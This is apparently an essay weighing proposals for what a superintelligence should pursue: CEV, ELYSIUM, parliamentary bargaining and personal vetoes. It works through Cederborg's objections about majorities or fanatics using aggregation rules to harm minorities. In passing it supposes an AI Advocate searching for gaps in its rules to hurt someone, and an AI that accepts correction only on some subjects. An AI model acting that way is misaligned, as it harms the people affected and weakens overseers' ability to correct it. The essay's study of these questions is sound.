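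Another superintelligence would run the physical world and allot computing power to the simulations. Yampolskiy lists this as an unsolved problem, along with people with extreme views who might sabotage other universes. He mostly avoids the question of how to treat created minds by supposing that an owner's companions are philosophical zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing. He gives no rule for what an owner may do to companions who do have experiences.

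The 5% would get nearly everything they asked for. Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they want. Besides spiteful people, that exception includes the compassionate 20% in the earlier case, who want to stop their neighbours from torturing the minds they create. It also includes anyone who wants a particular person to stay in the same world when that person would rather leave.

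### ELYSIUM

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), a LessWrong post, would also give people separate utopias, but with rules against abusing them. Each person's AI, called an Advocate, pursues that person's extrapolated volition within a domain that overlaps with nobody else's. People may pool their resources to live together. Baseline rules forbid unwanted torture and using a utopia as a weapon. Any mind that someone creates must enthusiastically consent to its creation.

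These rules would protect the minds that the selfish 80% wanted to torture, as long as the 80% did not write the rules. Roko suggests that the rules might come out of an AI-assisted negotiation when the system starts, in which case the 80% would take part. Consent is also a weak test when the owner's AI designs the mind that gives it. Roko concedes that many people would want a world full of others with themselves at the top, and gives the example of a man who fills a volcano lair with adoring catgirls. The catgirls consent but could have had better lives elsewhere, yet a ban on creating them would deny them lives they would have enjoyed. Roko settles for informed consent, perhaps with a check on how much of a mind's existence is miserable.

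In a comment on Roko's post, Cederborg showed how an Advocate could hurt someone without breaking any of these rules. Bob wishes nobody harm, but he wants an ethical AI to have built his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic. Bob's Advocate therefore creates OldSteve, a version of Steve who thinks he has a duty to exist and gladly consents. Nobody tortures OldSteve, but he suffers terribly because of how his mind works. Steve, who regards OldSteve as himself, is horrified.

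Roko proposed a "cosmic block", which would keep Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg answered that this would mean deleting Steve from the memory of everyone who knew him, along with every conversation about him, and that the AI would then have to extrapolate people from damaged memories. OldSteve is a contrived case, and a new rule could deal with him. Cederborg's more general worry is harder to answer. If an Advocate that is cleverer than the people who wrote the rules wants to hurt Steve, it can keep looking for gaps they missed.

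Roko also suggested a way to settle disputes about what goes on in other people's domains. Anyone could block a computation by giving up as many resources as it would use, and the system would destroy both sides' stakes. Since both lose, they have good reason to bargain. Cederborg objected that ten people with modest needs could destroy everything that nine others own. If everyone starts with equal shares, the ten spend nine shares and still have one to live on. He also imagined a majority of 55% doing this to everyone else. The same arithmetic gives the cost for other majorities:

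| Majority and minority | Part of its own resources the majority must give up |
|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 82% |
| 80% and 20% | 25% |
| 95% and 5% | 5.3% |
| 99% and 1% | 1% |

The smaller the minority, the cheaper it is to ruin. The 95% could wipe out the libertarians' domains and hardly notice the expense.

Roko replied that if ELYSIUM forbade such an attack, a majority that wanted to make one would stop anybody from building it. Cederborg did not think this followed. He argued that the majority attacks because it loses nothing it values by doing so, which does not mean it would take risks to keep the option. He also noted that the people who might oppose the project beforehand would be neither extrapolated nor coordinated. He seems right, and this helps Roko, because the builders could then add a rule protecting minorities without provoking the majority. But such a rule would be another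 collective decision that binds people who dislike it.

### Two wishes about one diary

Roko admits that ELYSIUM has difficulty with people who care about the whole universe, but expects most people to care more about their own surroundings. But even a small dispute can involve more than one person's surroundings. Suppose Anna promised her dying father that nobody would ever read his diary, and she wants to burn it. Her brother Ben wants to keep it and read it. Both know all the facts, and extrapolation doesn't change what either of them wants.

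The AI could give Anna a world where the diary has burned and Ben a world with a copy, but this would satisfy only Ben. It could also make Anna forget that the copy exists, but she wants the diary gone, not merely to believe it is gone, just as Fred wanted the diamond and not merely the belief that he had it. Under Roko's payment rule, reading a diary takes very little computing power, so Anna needs very little to block it. Ben can keep trying, and she can keep blocking him. If they have equal resources and care equally, neither can outlast the other, so they may bargain. Ben might agree to read only the pages about himself, but that would still break Anna's promise.

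CEV does no better if the rest of humanity doesn't care what happens to the diary. Giving extra weight to objections doesn't settle the dispute, because Anna objects to reading the diary and Ben objects to burning it. If the AI doesn't intervene, whoever has the diary decides what happens to it. A libertarian would probably ask whom the father left it to. But Ben may not accept that a dead man's will can bind him, and somebody has to settle that before anyone can say whether Anna is asking for power only over herself.

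## Majorities and small groups that want to hurt others: parliaments and personal vetoes

Ben wants to read a diary, and upsetting Anna is only a side effect. Some people do want others to suffer, and an AI that acts on humanity's wishes has to deal with that desire too. Whether hatreds cancel out, as Yudkowsky hoped, depends on who hates whom and how large the groups are.

Suppose humanity consists of ten equal groups in a circle, and each group hates the next one. Every group then has one enemy of its own size, so if all the wishes are equally strong and clear, giving objections any more weight than support protects every group. But if nine groups all hate the tenth, an objection must count more than nine times as much as support to save it. Equally strong mutual hatred cancels out only between groups of the same size. One of Yudkowsky's examples is India and Pakistan, but India has almost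 six times as many people. If everyone on both sides hated equally, the wishes against Pakistan would far outweigh those against India.

### A majority that barely cares

A majority can do great harm without hating anyone. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) imagines that 51% of humanity agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice", all else equal, if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The AI follows the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, which requires that an option win if it beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Such votes count how many people prefer each option but ignore how much they care, so the 51% win every vote and the AI hurts the 49% as much as it can.

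Persecuting half a country usually risks civil war, so a human majority with only a weak desire to do it would not try, but a superintelligence would remove that risk.

Yudkowsky's 2004 weighing rules lead to a different result because they count strength of feeling. If the majority's wish is a tenth as strong as the minority's, a toy calculation that multiplies each group's share of humanity by its strength of feeling gives the majority 0.051 and the minority 0.49. Cederborg's case is therefore an objection to head-to-head voting, but not to every version of CEV. The case also depends on an unusually united majority. If the 49% could win over slightly more than 1% of humanity, perhaps by offering them extra resources, some other option would defeat persecution in the vote.

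But counting strength of feeling requires a common scale, and a badly chosen scale can give one person control. One method rescales everyone's preferences so that they vary by the same amount across all possible outcomes, then adds them up. Cederborg considers someone who wants exactly one outcome and considers the rest equally worthless. Across a large number of outcomes, *N*, this person's preferences hardly vary, so rescaling puts the one good outcome about √*N* above the rest. For an ordinary person who likes half of all outcomes and dislikes the other half, the gap after rescaling is only 2. The person with one goal therefore outweighs eight billion ordinary opponents once √*N* passes 16 billion. That takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ outcomes, far fewer than a superintelligence would have to choose from.

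### Bargaining as if by lottery

Parliamentary CEV tries to protect minorities without measuring everyone's feelings on one scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested a parliament to help a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out the details in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Since this lottery might pick something that almost nobody wants, Newberry and Ord propose deceiving the delegates, who bargain as if the lottery will decide when in fact the option with the most votes wins.

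Arbital applies the idea to CEV, with delegates who represent extrapolated people instead of theories. The delegates expect that if they reach no deal, the AI will carry out the wish of one delegate picked at random, which is called the random-dictator baseline. Without a deal, the 51% would face a 49% chance that one of their intended victims decides everything, so they drop a plan they barely cared about.

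A smaller group can win concessions too, if it cares strongly about something that matters little to others. Suppose the people in Arbital's example who want animals protected are 5% of humanity. The other 95% could lose a great deal if an animal-rights activist won the lottery and ignored everything else the majority wanted. The majority can promise to leave animals alone in return for the activists' votes on other questions, and both sides do better than they would under the lottery.

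Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament also resists fanaticism, because a theory cannot get more delegates by assigning enormous stakes to every decision. This is true, but a delegate can still gain bargaining power by wanting to hurt the others. Cederborg points out that delegates for one person's moral theories rarely want to hurt one another, whereas some people in a population of billions certainly do.

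### What one per cent can demand

Cederborg described this problem earlier in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). In his example, a few fanatics think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. The heretics' delegates believe that each vote for this punishment gives it some chance of happening. To stop the fanatics' delegates from voting for it, they agree to a lesser punishment, which can still be horrific if the AI can think of something much worse. People who sincerely want a terrible punishment can therefore get more than people who want a mild one, though bluffing doesn't help because delegates represent what people really want.

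Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to Arbital's article in 2023. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery is worth this much to the other 99%:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

The lottery is worse than nothing for the 99%, so they would rather let the 1% have the whole future, as long as they are left with nothing rather than hell. This calculation assumes that the 99% all want the same heaven, that each of them enjoys it fully whichever of them wins, and that everyone judges a gamble by its average result. If the 99% disagree about heaven, the lottery is worth even less to them and the 1% can demand more.

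More generally, suppose a share *p* of humanity wants a hell that is *h* times as bad as heaven is good. To avoid the lottery, the rest would give up as much as *p* × (1 + *h*) of heaven's value. For a group of 1%, this gives:

| What the 1% would do to the rest if they won | The most the rest would give up |
|---|---|
| Leave them with nothing | 1% |
| A hell as bad as heaven is good | 2% |
| A hell 10 times as bad | 11% |
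| A hell 50 times as bad | 51% |
| A hell 100 times as bad | 101% |

A selfish 1% can claim about 1% of the future, and can get more only by wanting to harm others. The smaller the minority, the worse its hell must be: one person in a thousand can claim everything only if hell is at least 999 times as bad as heaven is good. When few people are deciding, a much milder harm is enough. A reviewer of Cederborg's 2023 post suggested imagining five people, one of them a sadist, deciding about cake and spanking. If a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good, the other four would rather give up all their cake than risk the lottery.

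These figures are upper limits. The 1% also want a deal, because without one they have a 99% chance of not getting their hell. The others could therefore hold out for better terms. The final terms depend on a bargaining rule that Arbital does not specify. The factor of 100 is only an illustration. If an AI could redesign minds so that joy was as intense as agony, the 1% could claim no more than 2%.

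Yudkowsky called the objection more than sufficient reason to give up the lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

### Changes that leave nobody worse off

Giving up the lottery brings back the first problem. Cederborg argues that without it, a united majority has no reason to bargain, and even a narrow one could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

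Davidad proposed keeping the lottery but letting delegates vote only for actions that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a superintelligence. That would rule out hell, but Cederborg replies that it would rule out every other option too, because among billions of people, somebody will think that whatever an AI does makes things worse, even if it does nothing.

A commenter on Cederborg's 2025 post doubted this and offered a counterexample. Nine heretics and one fanatic can share twenty new cakes. The fanatic enjoys cake, but he loses as much from each cake a heretic gets as he gains from one of his own. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, his net gain is worth two cakes and each heretic's is worth one. Everyone gains without anyone being tortured, but the fanatic gets more than half the cake because he resents the others having any.

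Cederborg answered with the example of Bob, who thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics. Bob would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the world's fate, and offering him other things he likes, such as cake, would not change his mind. If even one heretic refuses to be punished, no AI can satisfy both of them. The commenter put the chance that people like Bob would block every improvement at only 20%, arguing that extrapolation might change Bob's mind, the AI might create a successor that was unable to punish anyone, or the delegates might find some ingenious solution. Cederborg replied that extrapolation would have to change everyone like Bob, that Bob would regard creating such a successor as another way of not punishing, and that there is no solution for the delegates to find.

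The commenter then conceded that Davidad's rule fails because of Bob, and proposed instead that an action must leave nobody worse off than if the AI existed but did nothing. Under this rule, Bob could no longer object to the AI's existence. Cederborg introduced a second Bob, who does not think an idle AI is in charge of anything and so objects only once it acts. The commenter found this Bob less convincing and suggested ignoring any wish for another person to be worse off.

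But people can block each other without malice. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders reused the stones of a ruined temple in a later one, which is now also a ruin. Intef believes that anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than see the AI put them to any other use. If the AI does nothing, a badly designed rival AI will eventually destroy the stones and kill everyone, and both men would count that as an accident. So anything the AI does with the stones leaves at least one of them worse off by his own standards.

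Cederborg is probably right that no action would pass if every strong wish can block it. But it is strange to count every frustrated strong wish as a harm. Most people would not say that Bob is harmed when a heretic goes unpunished, or that Ahmose is harmed in the same way as someone under torture. Cederborg himself observes that economists who say a policy makes everyone better off silently ignore people who want heretics to burn. A workable no-harm rule has to specify openly which wishes about other people count.

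### A veto over wishes about oneself

Cederborg's 2023 post proposes a rule of this kind as a remedy. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The rule protects everyone whose wishes the AI extrapolates.

The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would no longer count, so their delegates would have no threat to make. In the table above, the 1% could claim no more than a selfish group of the same size. The mild wish of the 51% to hurt the 49% would not count either. Unlike extra weight for objections, this protection is as strong for one person as for half of humanity.

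How much it protects Steve depends on which preferences count as "about" him. Suppose 95% of people want to clear a forest that the other 5% consider sacred. The majority's wish is about trees. Or suppose the majority want no unfamiliar worship in their own streets. That wish is about their surroundings, but the AI could satisfy it by removing the worshippers. If the AI reads "about" narrowly, a majority can get rid of people without having any preference about them. But if a wish is about anyone it affects, everyone has a veto over almost everything. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading would stop the fanatics. That seems right, but they are an easy case because they specifically want the heretics to suffer.

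The rule also covers only the people the AI extrapolates, so it would not give a veto to minds created later, such as OldSteve or the victims of the selfish 80%.

The well-being clause causes a different problem. Either condition is enough, so a preference that counts as concern for Steve doesn't need his approval. A majority that wants to take a minority's children to save their souls is concerned for the children's well-being as the majority understands it. The AI could instead try to determine what would really be good for the children, but the two faiths disagree about that. If it left the question to each person's own extrapolated judgement, the clause would add little to the approval requirement. Dropping the clause would end this kind of paternalism towards adults, but it could also mean ignoring parents' concern for a baby who has no view about what the AI should consider.

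In 2025, Cederborg stated the requirement without the clause, saying that each person should have "meaningful influence" over which preferences about her the AI adopts. This version avoids the paternalism but does not specify how much influence counts as meaningful. He considers such influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

Cederborg also mentions a puzzle from the economist Amartya Sen, in which control over one's own affairs conflicts with what everybody wants. A prude and a libertine have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the libertine reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. Cederborg's rule can avoid this outcome if people can trade approvals,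 because the prude can agree to let the libertine's wish about him count if the libertine agrees not to read the book.

### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg goes further and argues that no AI can both do what a group wants and give each member this influence. In the example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and everyone, including Dave, feels equally strongly. They agree about everything else, including that the will of the group is to change Dave, and nobody has any views about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, but an AI that gives him influence over preferences about him would leave him alone.

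The argument is valid, but it assumes that nobody cares about autonomy. Most people do, and a group that does might want the AI to let Dave decide what to do with his own knuckles, in which case the two AIs would behave alike. Cederborg shows that a guarantee for Dave cannot depend on what the group wants. Yudkowsky let the group's wishes settle such questions, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to depart from CEV.

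Yudkowsky would object that the programmers were then overruling humanity. Cederborg answers that humanity has no will to overrule until somebody chooses a way of settling disagreements. Head-to-head voting, a lottery and rescaled preferences each give the same eight billion people a different collective will. He compares a group and its members to a man named Gregg and his cells. If Gregg wants to upload his mind and leave no living cells behind, an AI that serves him will kill all his cells, and it will be working as intended. Similarly, an AI that serves a group may be terrible for the people in it.

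The comparison exaggerates, because Gregg's cells have no wishes of their own and no influence on his wishes. A group's decision depends on what its members want, so it will usually serve their interests better than Gregg's decisions serve his cells' interests. But a small minority has very little influence on the group's decision, and Cederborg is worried about the people in such minorities.

### Who may reject a version of CEV

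If the way of combining wishes matters so much, someone might check it before the AI acts on it. Cederborg examines three proposals that would let a person reject a version of CEV:

- **A correctable AI.** The designers build an AI that accepts correction and can explain what their plan would lead to. But they first have to define what accepting correction means, and if they get that wrong, they may have no second chance. The AI may also accept correction on some subjects and not on others.
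- **A Last Judge.** The extrapolated judge discussed earlier could veto the chosen version, with the same risk that the programmers extrapolate the wrong mind.
- **An extrapolated person who chooses the rules.** The programmers extrapolate a man named Tim and let him decide how to combine everyone's wishes. This is not a technical problem with one right answer that a cleverer Tim would be sure to find. He could choose parliamentary CEV without making any technical mistake.

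Cederborg concludes that all three might help but that none makes a bad plan safe to attempt. They would work equally well with an AI that gave everyone a personal veto, so they don't settle which AI to build. They also give a designer, a judge or Tim the power of rejection. Steve, whom the AI may hurt, has no say unless one of those people speaks up for him.

Some commenters thought Cederborg was examining the wrong plans. Seth Herd argued that developers are much more likely to build an AI that follows instructions, partly because they would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. Another commenter agreed, and added that anyone who combines thousands of people's values has to make moral choices, so the supposed will of society ends up being the designer's. Cederborg replied that building an AI that follows instructions does not rule out CEV later. Arbital recommends building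 a more limited AI first, and whoever controlled that AI could still use it to launch a version of CEV that nobody had examined properly. Until then, a minority would depend on the people giving the instructions.
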